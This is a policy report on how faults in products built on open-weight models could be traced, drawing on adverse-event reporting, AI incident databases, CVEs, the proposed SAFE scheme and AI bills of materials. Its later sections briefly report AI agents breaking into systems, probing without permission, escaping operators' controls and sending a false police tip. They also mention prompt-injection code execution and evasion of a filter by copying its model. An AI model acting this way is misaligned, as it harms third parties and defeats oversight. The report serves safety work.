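The FDA's 2017 naming policy therefore adds four meaningless letters to the name of each new biologic. Mylan's version of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab is trastuzumab-dkst, and Celltrion's is trastuzumab-pkrb. An analyst can group all versions by the first part of the name and separate them by the suffix. The suffixes also make it less likely that a pharmacist will dispense the wrong version. They help with tracing only if people write them down, and a busy doctor may well write just "trastuzumab".

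Reports on AI products would need to include both the base model's name and a hash of the exact weights. The name would let an analyst combine cases from all the model's derivatives, and the hash would identify which derivative each product used. If invented text appeared in five products that all used the same quantized copy of the model, and in none that used the original, the analyst would contact whoever quantized it.

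### What can distort the ratio

Most adverse events never reach a database, but this doesn't have to affect the ratio. If people filed only a tenth of the reports in the first example, M's products would have 4 cases in 40 reports and everything else about 19 in 960. The ratio would still be about 5, and M would still pass. If they filed only a twentieth, M would have two cases, too few to pass.

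Under-reporting does more damage when it is uneven. A clinician who deletes an invented sentence before signing a note may not think it worth reporting, while one who finds a frozen screen calls the manufacturer. In an example from Babic and colleagues, doctors find a triage tool useless and ignore it. Nobody files a report, because being unhelpful doesn't ordinarily count as a malfunction.

Publicity can create a signal even when the products don't differ. Suppose invented text makes up 2% of reports for every model, so M's products have 8 cases among their 400 reports. Then a newspaper publishes a story about M, and people who use its products become five times as likely to report invented text. M now has 40 cases in 432 reports, and the ratio rises from 1 to 4.6 although the model hasn't changed. The Associated Press investigation of Whisper could have had this effect on clinicians who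 used tools built on Whisper. An analyst can check whether the reports increased only after the story came out, and whether the events in them happened earlier.

An unrelated problem can also hide a signal. If a bad update locked users out of M's products and they sent 800 reports about it, the 40 cases of invented text would be only 3.3% of M's reports, and the ratio would fall from 5 to 1.7. Analysts can correct for this by excluding the lockout reports and recalculating the ratio.

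Even an undistorted ratio doesn't measure how risky a product is. In the original example, 10% of the reports on M's products describe invented text, but the products might have invented text in one document out of a hundred or one out of a million. The FDA warns against using device reports to calculate rates of adverse events or to compare rates between devices. For products built on open-weight models, download counts can't supply the missing number of users.

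### Why a signal doesn't prove a cause

In a review of MAUDE, KFF Health News found more than 4,500 reports since August 2017 in which an implanted heart pump, the HeartMate 3, may have caused or contributed to a patient's death. In nearly 90% of them, the manufacturer said it had found no problem with the pump or how people had used it. Patients who need such a pump are already very ill, and many would die even if every pump worked perfectly. But the manufacturer has an interest in clearing its product, and the number of reports can't show whether its findings are correct.

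A rise in reports after a change to a product is more suggestive, but it still doesn't prove that the change caused harm. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the device's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Acclarent, which sold the device, added machine learning in 2021, and the FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients who had strokes have sued.

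Acclarent's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, argues that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. That is a fair description of what adverse-event reports can establish. Surgeons may have used TruDi in many more operations after 2021, or become more likely to report problems. But a more than twelvefold increase is a good reason to investigate. The useful evidence would be how often the old and new software get an instrument's position wrong in the same operation.

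Invented text could be more common with M for reasons unrelated to its weights. For example, product makers might choose M for emergency departments because it is fast, and the background noise there would make any speech recogniser less accurate. To check, an investigator could run the same recordings through M and unrelated models, as in the replay test. This comparison isn't possible with drugs, since doctors can't give a patient the same illness again and see what happens without the drug.

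The FDA publishes some of the patterns it is looking into for drugs in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. For devices, reports are only one of its sources. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) argues for much more active surveillance, which would use data from routine medical care without waiting for someone to file a report. A hospital could do this with its discharge letters by regularly comparing a random sample with the patients' prescriptions. It could then also calculate a real error rate, because it would know how many letters it had checked.

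### What the reports on AI devices show

Babic and colleagues looked at 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2023 and found 943 adverse-event reports. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 of them. These counts don't show that the two products were the most dangerous, because they may have had more users or manufacturers that were more careful about reporting.

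Many of the reports lacked basic information, and they were less complete than device reports in general.

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | Devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The categories were unreliable too. Manufacturers had classified 91% of the events as malfunctions and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose monitor, but one report stated that the death was unrelated to the device, and the other gave no indication that the device was involved. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake.

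A device can be unsafe even if it has few reports. One system for monitoring patients' heart signals had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

Other studies found that most AI devices have no reports. Ren and colleagues checked 903 AI devices against MAUDE reports published up to August 2024 and found reports for 52 (5.8%). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports for 5.2% of devices cleared by July 2023, a lower rate than earlier research had found for comparable devices without AI.

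One explanation is that AI devices fail less often, since many are pure software with no battery to overheat or part to break. But Ren and colleagues also found that 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled had no matching report in MAUDE and no safety notice in their European data. Some matches probably failed because names differed, but the search still found no warning for about half of the devices with a problem serious enough for a recall.

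It is also hard to tell how often the AI itself was at fault. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest may have nothing to do with AI, or the person reporting may not have known that a model was involved. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* traces 82% of 266 MAUDE events to problems with getting data into the system and 11% to the device, including its algorithms. Problems with how people used the devices were more prominent when patients were harmed.

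These proportions may not carry over to products built on open-weight models. Many of the devices in these studies do one narrow task, such as reading a scan or measuring glucose, and a wrong reading can be checked against another test. An invented sentence in a medical note, by contrast, can look normal to the next doctor who reads it.

Some AI faults don't show up in any individual report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease when only 30 of them have it. No single result is clearly a malfunction, since a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The error is obvious only when someone looks at all 100 results together. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers file quarterly updates whenever they significantly change a device's training data or the conditions in which people use it. If manufacturers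 also had to include any change of base model in those updates, investigators could compare the date of the change with any rise in reports.

MAUDE would still cover only medical devices. A program that just drafts documents may not meet the legal definition of one, and a customer-service bot built on the same model certainly doesn't. People harmed by those products would have to report the failure elsewhere, such as to an AI incident database that accepts reports about any kind of system.

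## Where AI failures are reported today

Outside medicine, someone who runs into a faulty AI product can report it to a public database, an AI developer or an organisation that handles security flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of these channels. Most collected only the name of the AI model, or left any further details to an open text box. That can work when people use the model directly, but a shopper who gets a false answer from a customer-service bot usually knows only the shop's name.

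The table covers seven of the channels. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, while hazards and vulnerabilities are conditions that could lead to an incident.

| Channel | Whose systems | Failures accepted | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone's | Incidents, hazards, vulnerabilities | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| OECD reporting framework | Anyone's | Incidents, hazards, vulnerabilities | 7 | 29 | No |
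| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Anyone's | Hazards, vulnerabilities | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Anyone's | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| OpenAI content form | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Google AI vulnerability form | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| Anthropic vulnerability form | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |

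### What the public databases check

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database. Its editors filter the submissions and group news reports about the same event. An entry therefore shows that someone published an account of a failure and that the editors accepted it, but not that anyone reran the input or inspected the product.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor, whose software searches the web for news stories about AI incidents and classifies them. Nobody submits reports to it, so it misses incidents that the news doesn't cover, such as a wrong dose that a nurse corrects before it hurts anyone.

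Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that the independent databases often lack the information people need to learn from a failure. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, but the companies have the logs. They contrast this with a US database of dam failures that draws on federal programmes, professional bodies and the engineers who work on dams.

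The OECD also published a common reporting framework in 2025. Longpre and colleagues found that it covers 21 of the kinds of information they looked for, compared with nine for the AI Incident Database. The public can't use it to submit reports, but some governments, including the Dutch, use it to share information internally.

### Developers' own forms

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accept reports only about their own systems, and they sort failures differently. OpenAI has one form for harmful content and another for security flaws. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, in which someone uses text to manipulate a model, but its vulnerability programme accepts reports of only three. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know some of these channels existed.

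Developers said that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (such as through a website or another company's product) and the user's location. For a product built on open weights, they would also need to know which derivative it used and what software ran it. Few users could supply these details. A clinician with a faulty transcript might complain to OpenAI about Whisper, but only if the vendor had disclosed that its tool was built on Whisper.

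The comparison includes no form from Alibaba or Meta, although their models have many derivatives. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' models.

### Which faults get a CVE identifier

Software security has a better way to track a shared flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own number. Authorised organisations, including many software companies, assign the numbers, and the non-profit MITRE helps settle disputes. If a hundred products contain the same faulty software library, their makers and customers can look up the same number.

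The programme covers security flaws, weaknesses that someone could exploit to read private data, tamper with a system or shut it down. Flaws in the software that runs a model fit this definition easily. For example, CVE-2024-37032 is a flaw in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on your own computer. CVE-2023-29374 is a flaw in LangChain, a library for building products around language models. A malicious prompt could make LangChain's maths component run any code the attacker chose.

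An attack on a model can also qualify for a CVE entry. CVE-2019-20634 describes how someone could copy the model behind an email filter by collecting the scores it attached to messages, then use the copy to write emails that the filter would let through. Longpre and colleagues list only this entry and the LangChain one as CVEs related to machine learning, which is too few if flaws in software such as Ollama are included.

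Whisper's invented sentences don't fit the programme well, because Whisper can write words where a recording is silent without anyone attacking it. A model can also misread a decimal point or rank job applicants unfairly without being attacked. These faults will rarely get a number, even though they can hurt more people than many security flaws do.

It is also harder to say which versions of a model have a fault. The Ollama entry can cover every version before 0.1.34 because each version either contains the faulty code or doesn't. A model might obey a malicious prompt in three runs out of a hundred, while a fine-tuned derivative might obey it in one. Somebody would have to decide what rate counts as vulnerable and then test each derivative.

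A company can change a hosted model without telling its customers, and then nobody outside the company can reproduce a flaw reported in the earlier version. Downloaded weights don't change, and a hash identifies them exactly, so a numbering system for model faults could start with open-weight models. It would have to accept faults unrelated to security.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is the closest thing to a CVE list for AI failures. It accepts security, ethics and performance failures and records the affected models, so Whisper's invented text could have an entry there. But AVID has no equivalent of the network of software companies that assign CVE numbers for their own products.

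### From an entry to the base model

The AI Incident Database has an entry, based on 2023 news reports, about a Belgian man who died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. Readers can trace the app to its base model only because journalists asked about it and identified it as GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI.

A co-founder of Chai told Vice that it would be wrong to blame GPT-J, because Chai itself had tuned the chatbot to be more emotional and engaging. If that is right, other products built on GPT-J wouldn't necessarily behave the same way. An investigator would need the conversations and Chai's exact weights to check this, and news stories don't provide them.

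The Ollama and LangChain entries are more precise about versions, but they don't identify a base model either. They name the faulty software, which could be running any of thousands of models. That is the right information for those flaws, since changing the model wouldn't fix them. But a firm could check its products against every relevant CVE and still not learn that its model invents text.

### A government system for adverse events

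*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a central reporting database for AI, run by or with the government, like those for drugs and medical devices. Developers and the people who use their models would have to report a narrow set of severe events and could choose to report less severe ones.

The two tiers are meant to prevent a flood of poor reports. If the law required companies to report anything that might be a failure, some would send in vague or trivial cases to be safe, and others would do the minimum. Gailmard and colleagues argue that either response would make the database less useful. They leave the choice of fields, deadlines and protections for reporters to whoever sets up the system. The choice of fields matters most for tracing a shared fault, because a form without the base model's name would recreate the problem in MAUDE.

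One objection is cost. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Anthropic had received $4 billion from Amazon alone. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from the same group, answers that a government could start small, expand over time and work with partners, without creating a new agency. That is plausible for building the database, but reading the reports is the larger expense, as the FDA's two million device reports a year suggest. This expense would grow as more people used the system. Software could sort the routine reports, but people would still have to investigate signs of a possible problem.

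### Separating learning from punishment

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power to healthcare. They define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so, which includes near misses such as a wrong dose that a nurse corrected in time. They mainly conclude that a reporting system can rarely both learn from failures and punish those responsible, because companies won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them.

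They therefore suggest separate systems. Regulators could receive compulsory reports from companies and complaints from the public, while an agency with no power to punish anyone could collect voluntary reports. Their model for the voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and other aviation workers send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA keeps the senders' identities secret, and they get some protection from penalties.

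Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of sources. For example, farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state governments contribute information about pesticide injuries. Like pesticides, AI products have long supply chains.

This will produce duplicate reports, but they can be useful. Wei and Heim's longer version (2025) cites a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, in which air traffic staff submitted 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. Similarly, a clinician could describe the wrong dose and the product maker could add the model's hash.

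### One report for every affected party

Security researchers often find a flaw before it has hurt anyone. Under coordinated disclosure, they tell the affected companies privately and give them time to fix it before publishing the details. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises a proposal by Longpre and others to extend this practice to all AI flaws, including those unrelated to security. Researchers would fill in a standard report, and a central organisation would sort the reports and send them to everyone affected.

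Many developers' terms of use discourage outsiders from testing their models. A proposal described by Stanford HAI would protect researchers who act in good faith from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. Losing an account matters less with open weights, because a researcher can run the model without one. Legal protection could still matter, particularly when researchers test somebody else's product.

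*FLARE-AI* describes a working tool based on these ideas. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The tool's form has up to 30 fields, 6 of them required. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, and the answers determine which other questions appear. The tool then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter can send it to dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. According to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, telling a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

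Some evidence is illegal to possess or send. If an image model produces sexual images of children, a researcher who attaches an example to a report could be committing a crime. The tool blocks such reports and directs people to the proper authorities. Of the 12 existing channels, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this.

Making reports easier to send could also overwhelm the recipients. Security researchers warned the designers about floods of near-identical reports with slightly different prompts, and suggested software that recognises similar ones. For inherited faults, that software would have to compare the products as well as the descriptions, or it might merge reports from several firms into one and hide the evidence that their products share a fault.

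The designers have tested early versions with security researchers, but they haven't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also haven't addressed flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which they leave to future work. If a report names a model, the tool suggests that model's developer as a recipient, but it doesn't yet identify which derivatives and products might have the same flaw.

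### The SAFE draft

On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting incidents involving AI agents. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE would collect reports in confidence, look for recurring failures, and publish advice and tests for other organisations to use. It would cover open and proprietary systems, and its reviews would extend to supply chains.

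According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members of the proposed scheme could include developers, deployers, cloud providers and independent researchers. They would report an agent that broke into another organisation's systems, exposed confidential information or kept probing a live system after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. Members would have to report an incident even if the agent mistakenly believed it was in a simulation.

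Members would keep the prompts, a record of the agent's actions, and its permissions. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data.

The alliance cites NASA's aviation system as its model, but SAFE offers no formal legal protection to companies that report. Hoefer (2026) warns in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a useful report states what failed and when the company knew, which is what someone suing the company would want to prove. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" to the proposal, but supporting a draft is easier than filing a damaging report, and no member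 had yet had to file one under SAFE. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends that governments test legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.

Deadlines also don't help until someone notices the incident. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A four-day limit that started on detection would not have shortened most of that delay.

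SAFE is still a proposal. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website (*AI security has to be built in the open*) still listed it as a request for comments. The alliance became part of the Linux Foundation on 14 September (Linux Foundation, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when the SAFE draft came out. Hugging Face helped write the draft after OpenAI models had broken into its systems.

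US agencies have since set up related channels. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on agents that escape their operators' controls during training or testing. It includes ways to share information about incidents and near misses. Like SAFE, the guidance mostly covers what agents do without permission, so it wouldn't apply to a model that writes the wrong dose.

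### One failure in each of forty products

Suppose 40 small firms sell products built on the same open-weight model, M. Some serve clinics and others serve accountants, schools or shops. M occasionally changes a number when it summarises a document. Each product has made this mistake once, and each time a customer noticed and corrected it.

The existing channels would probably miss the pattern. There is no news story for the OECD's monitor to find, and no security flaw that would get a CVE number. M's developer may have a report form, but the customers don't know they are using M, and each firm gets only one complaint.

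SAFE wouldn't require a report either, because no agent broke into a system or exposed a secret. If M had leaked confidential data once in each product, its members would have to report it, but a small firm that hadn't joined SAFE wouldn't.

Under the system Gailmard and colleagues propose, reporting a wrong number that somebody corrected in time would probably be voluntary. Under the screening rule for medical databases, M would need at least three cases to be flagged. The chance of reaching three depends on how many customers report the mistake and how many of those reports can be linked to M. These figures assume the cases are independent.

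| Customers who report | A quarter of reports linked to M | Half linked | All linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 32% | 78% |
| 30% | 59% | 95% | Over 99% |

Naming the model in each report can make up for many missing reports. If only 10% of customers report but every report can be linked to M, the chance of collecting three linked cases is higher than if 30% report and only a quarter of their reports can be linked. Naming the model may also be easier than getting more customers to report, since firms know what they built their products on and nobody can make every customer fill in a form. The three cases would still have to pass the statistical tests used in disproportionality analysis, and investigators would then need to replay the inputs.

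The separate systems that Wei and Heim recommend could scatter the evidence. If the 40 products were spread evenly over eight industries, each with its own database, each database would cover only five products. Even with 30% of customers reporting and half the reports linked to M, a given database would have only about a 3% chance of reaching three cases. The databases would need a common format and a way to search them together. Wei and Heim discuss a shared reporting standard as one way to connect such systems.

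*FLARE-AI* provides a common format for reports, but its tool doesn't store them. If 40 customers had bought different products from different firms, each could send a well-written report to the seller, and nobody would see more than one. To connect the reports, the customers would also have to send copies to the same database, and the database would have to record that all 40 products contained M.

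Each firm could add the model's name and hash to the complaint and forward it to the database, though a firm that fears a lawsuit may prefer not to. The database's operators could also identify the model from the product's name and version, if the firm had published a list of the product's components.

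## Bills of materials that name the model inside a product

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components in a program, including those inside other components. Its main use is to quickly identify which products contain a particular component. For an AI product, that component could be the base model.

### The search for Log4j

In December 2021, security researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to keep logs. If an attacker got a certain line of text into the log, for example by typing it into a login form, the server could download and run the attacker's code. The library's maintainers soon released a fix for the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2021-44228.

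Many companies couldn't say which of their products contained Log4j. Often their programmers had never chosen it, because it came inside another library. Staff had to search their servers and write to their suppliers, who were doing the same search.

With bills of materials, the search has four steps.

1. Each time the maker builds a new version of its product, a tool lists every component with an identifier and a hash. The identifier for one version of Log4j is `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1`, which gives the source, the name and the version.
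2. When someone finds a flaw, the library's maintainers publish an advisory that lists the affected versions.
3. The maker, or a customer with a copy of the list, runs a program that compares the advisory with its bills of materials. A matching hash shows that the product contains exactly that file, even if somebody renamed it.
4. The maker investigates and states whether the product is affected. A common format for these statements, VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), has four answers: affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation.

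The last step is necessary because a product can contain a faulty component and still be safe. The Log4j flaw depended on one small part of the library, and some companies deleted that part while they waited for an update. Their products would still match the advisory, but the companies could truthfully answer "not affected".

The maintainers publish one advisory and every company checks its own lists, so nobody needs a central register of products. This would suit open-weight models well, because their developers don't know who has copies.

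### What the G7 list contains

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*. It lists 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, that a bill of materials for an AI product should include.

| Cluster | Elements | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill of materials itself: its author, date and format, and how the components relate to each other |
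| System level properties | 9 | The whole product: its name, version, producer, components and data flows |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, identifier, version, producer, hash, licence, training and limitations |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The origin, content, sensitivity and licence of the data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the product |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities |
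| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and measures such as uptime |

A model's parent can appear in two places. The metadata cluster has a field for relationships, which can record that one component is "largely derived from" another. The models cluster has a description field, which should include the model's lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned from or trained to imitate (distillation). A program can easily search the relationships field, but it will struggle with the description field if the maker just writes "based on a popular open model".

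Including distillation is useful because a distilled model may contain none of its predecessor's weights. A complete description would therefore show links that a family tree of derivatives misses, such as those between Whisper and the speech recognisers trained on its transcripts.

The G7 agencies state that the elements on the list "are not mandatory" and create no requirements or standards. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), an announcement by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, adds that the G7 document will probably change as AI develops.

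In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that an optional list can't serve as a minimum. The US government's first list for ordinary software, published in 2021, set a baseline that customers could ask for. The G7 list mixes simple fields, such as a model's name, with open-ended ones, such as its "security controls", which two companies could fill in completely differently. Friedman and Leiserson also criticise the G7 agencies for writing the list without broad input from the people who would have to use it.

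They suggest a smaller core of nine fields for each model. These include the supplier, which is whoever the product maker got the model from, and the origin, which is the organisation that created it. In the discharge-letter example, the supplier is the volunteer who uploaded the quantized version and the origin is the developer of the base model. If invented doses appear only in products with that supplier, the quantization is the most likely cause. If they appear in products with the same origin but different suppliers, investigators should look at the base model.

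### Ordinary software lists and the two formats

In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations replaced the 2021 baseline for software bills of materials with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The new document applies to all software, including AI, but adds no fields specific to AI. According to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, it increases the number of fields from seven to 17 and creates no new legal requirement.

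| | General list (July 2026) | G7 list for AI (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fields | 17 | 50 |
| Relationships between components | One component needs another in order to work | One component includes another, or is largely derived from it |
| What to hash | Executable files | Weights or other model files |
| Producer | One organisation per component | Several, such as those that trained and fine-tuned the model |
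| Training data | No fields | 10 fields |

The difference in relationships matters most for tracing a fault. A fine-tuned model with its own full set of weights runs without the model it came from, so the general definition doesn't count the base model as a dependency, and the product maker has no reason to list it. The maker might even leave out the weights, because the general list makes non-code files optional, although CISA counts AI systems among the possible components. A maker could follow the general list fully and still produce a document that is useless for finding an inherited fault. The G7 agencies intend their elements to add to the general ones, so an AI product should have both.

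Makers usually write a bill of materials in one of two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, and both can record a model's parent. CycloneDX lists the parent in an ancestors section of the model's own entry. SPDX gives the model and its parent separate entries and adds a statement that the model descends from the parent. The choice makes little difference if search tools can read both. The software company JFrog lets customers export a model's record in either format, according to its *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog*.

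The ancestor section predates its use for AI. When somebody copies and changes an ordinary library, the CycloneDX entry for the changed version includes the original as an ancestor. A fine-tuned model fits this pattern closely.

### A sample entry

Below is a shortened, made-up entry for the discharge-letter program. It follows the pattern in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, which uses a fictional speech model and its base model as an example. Real hashes would be much longer.

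```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "application",
      "name": "letter-drafter",
      "version": "3.2"
    }
  },
  "components": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "letter-drafter-notes",
    "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c41f..."}],
    "pedigree": {
      "ancestors": [{
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
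        "name": "M-8B-4bit",
        "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "93aa..."}],
        "pedigree": {
          "ancestors": [{
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "M-8B",
            "purl": "pkg:huggingface/m-lab/m-8b@4f1c...",
            "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7be0..."}]
          }]
        }
      }]
    }
  }]
}
```

The entry lists three models, with each model's parent nested inside its record. The outermost record is for the software firm's fine-tuned model, which runs in the product. Its parent is M-8B-4bit, the volunteer's quantized version, and its grandparent is M-8B, the developer's original release.

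Suppose the developer discovers that M-8B misreads decimal points and publishes an advisory with the identifier and the hash `7be0...`. A search program checks the fine-tuned model's hash, `c41f...`, and then its parent's, `93aa...`, and finds no match. It then checks the grandparent, whose hash and `purl` field, which contains the identifier, both match. A program that checked only the model running in the product would have missed this match.

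The result depends on whether the volunteer named M-8B. If not, the software firm may not know where the quantized version came from, and its list will stop at M-8B-4bit. The search then finds nothing, and the firm could wrongly conclude that its product is safe. CISA's document encourages this conclusion because it says recipients should be able to rule out a vulnerability when the list doesn't contain the affected component.

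The remedy is to record what is missing. CISA wants authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. An entry that lists M-8B-4bit's parent as unknown would at least prompt the firm to run the developer's test inputs on its product.

### How complete the records are

Product makers will probably fill in much of this information automatically, with tools that read a model's Hugging Face page. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) measured how well this works. The researchers started with 2.94 million public model records and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They generated a bill of materials in CycloneDX format for each model, using an open-source tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The tool also scores completeness out of 100.

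The average score was 54.3, and the scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7.

| Category | Average completeness |
|---|---|
| Required fields | 100% |
| Basic information, such as name, version and licence | 81.8% |
| Links to other sources | 68.0% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 40.0% |
| Model-card fields, such as limitations and training data | 19.5% |

The perfect result for required fields is less impressive than it looks, because the tool can fill in fields like the format's name and the document's serial number for any model. Descriptions are a better test. Nearly every file had one, but only 211 of the 97,940 contained more than placeholder text. About 39% of the files named a dataset, 17% listed technical limitations and 10% had a safety-risk assessment.

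The tool may have caused some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 files had anything in the field for intended use, although many model cards on Hugging Face discuss it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information could affect which fields appear. The scores therefore measure what a maker would get from this tool today, which may be less than a careful person could find on the same pages.

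The study does not report how often the files identified the base model. It did not tally the fields for the parent model or the hash of the weights, the two used to make the match in the sample entry. Many of the 269 models with the highest score were quantized or redistributed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen. A copy could apparently get the highest score without naming the model it was copied from.

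For *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2.75 million models on Hugging Face in March 2026 for a base-model tag, which names a model's parent. Only 25.8% had a usable one. Even among the most-downloaded fifth, 54.3% had no tag. Some models have no parent to name, but Lan and colleagues estimate that these base models make up less than 1% of the total. They also warn that many existing tags are wrong, because users copy them from other pages or edit them.

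Each additional link between a product and its base model makes the base model harder to identify. If 45.7% of popular models name their parent, and each link is independent, a product maker who has to follow two links will reach the base model about 21% of the time, and one who has to follow three will reach it less than 10% of the time.

People who work with these models report similar trouble. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), only 27.9% of people who publish models on Hugging Face, and 31.4% of developers who use them in software on GitHub, had been able to trace the lineage of a model they wanted to reuse. Both groups complained of missing links between models, inconsistent names and the lack of a standard format. To verify a base model, they mostly relied on its metadata and the uploader's reputation instead of inspecting the model itself. A bill of materials would provide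 a standard format, but if a maker copies a wrong tag into it, the error will spread.

Software can fill some of the gaps. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied 317,133 language models, more than half of which had no entry for their licence or for how they were made from their parent model. Most models come with a configuration file, which lists the settings that software needs to load the weights. Derivatives tend to lose certain general settings and gain others specific to their task or to quantization. A classifier trained on the names of these settings and on the model's tags predicted the missing entries. It identified the type of model correctly 97.7% of the time and its task 91.3% of the time.

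With the predictions added, the number of chains in which researchers could see how each model was made rose from 31,795 to 131,788. But the method predicts only how someone made a derivative, so it can't identify a missing parent model. The configuration file sometimes names the parent. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the file for a chatbot named rockchatbot, and the file still contains the name of DialoGPT-small, a Microsoft model that is apparently the chatbot's parent. A product maker could check for a leftover name like this in a minute.

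### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Companies usually put a library like Log4j into their products unchanged, so the same file, with the same hash, appears across those products. But almost any modification to a model, including fine-tuning and quantization, produces a new hash. Even saving identical weights in another file format changes the hash, although the model behaves the same. Adapters are an exception, because the product contains the original base model's file alongside the adapter, and that file's hash will match.

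Hashing smaller pieces of a model would help in some other cases. Lan and colleagues designed a model storage system that hashes each tensor (a block of weights) as well as the whole file. If someone fine-tunes only a few layers, the hashes of the unchanged tensors will still match those of the base model. This fails when the modification changes every tensor, as quantizing the whole model usually does. The hash can then identify the parent model only if someone recorded the link between them.

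A second difference is that a model's behavioural faults don't come from a faulty line of code. With Log4j, a company could look for the dangerous part of the library and delete it. Nobody can open a file of weights and find the part that makes the model misread decimal points. Friedman and Leiserson make the related point that a bill of materials for AI can show what a product consists of but can't fully capture how it behaves.

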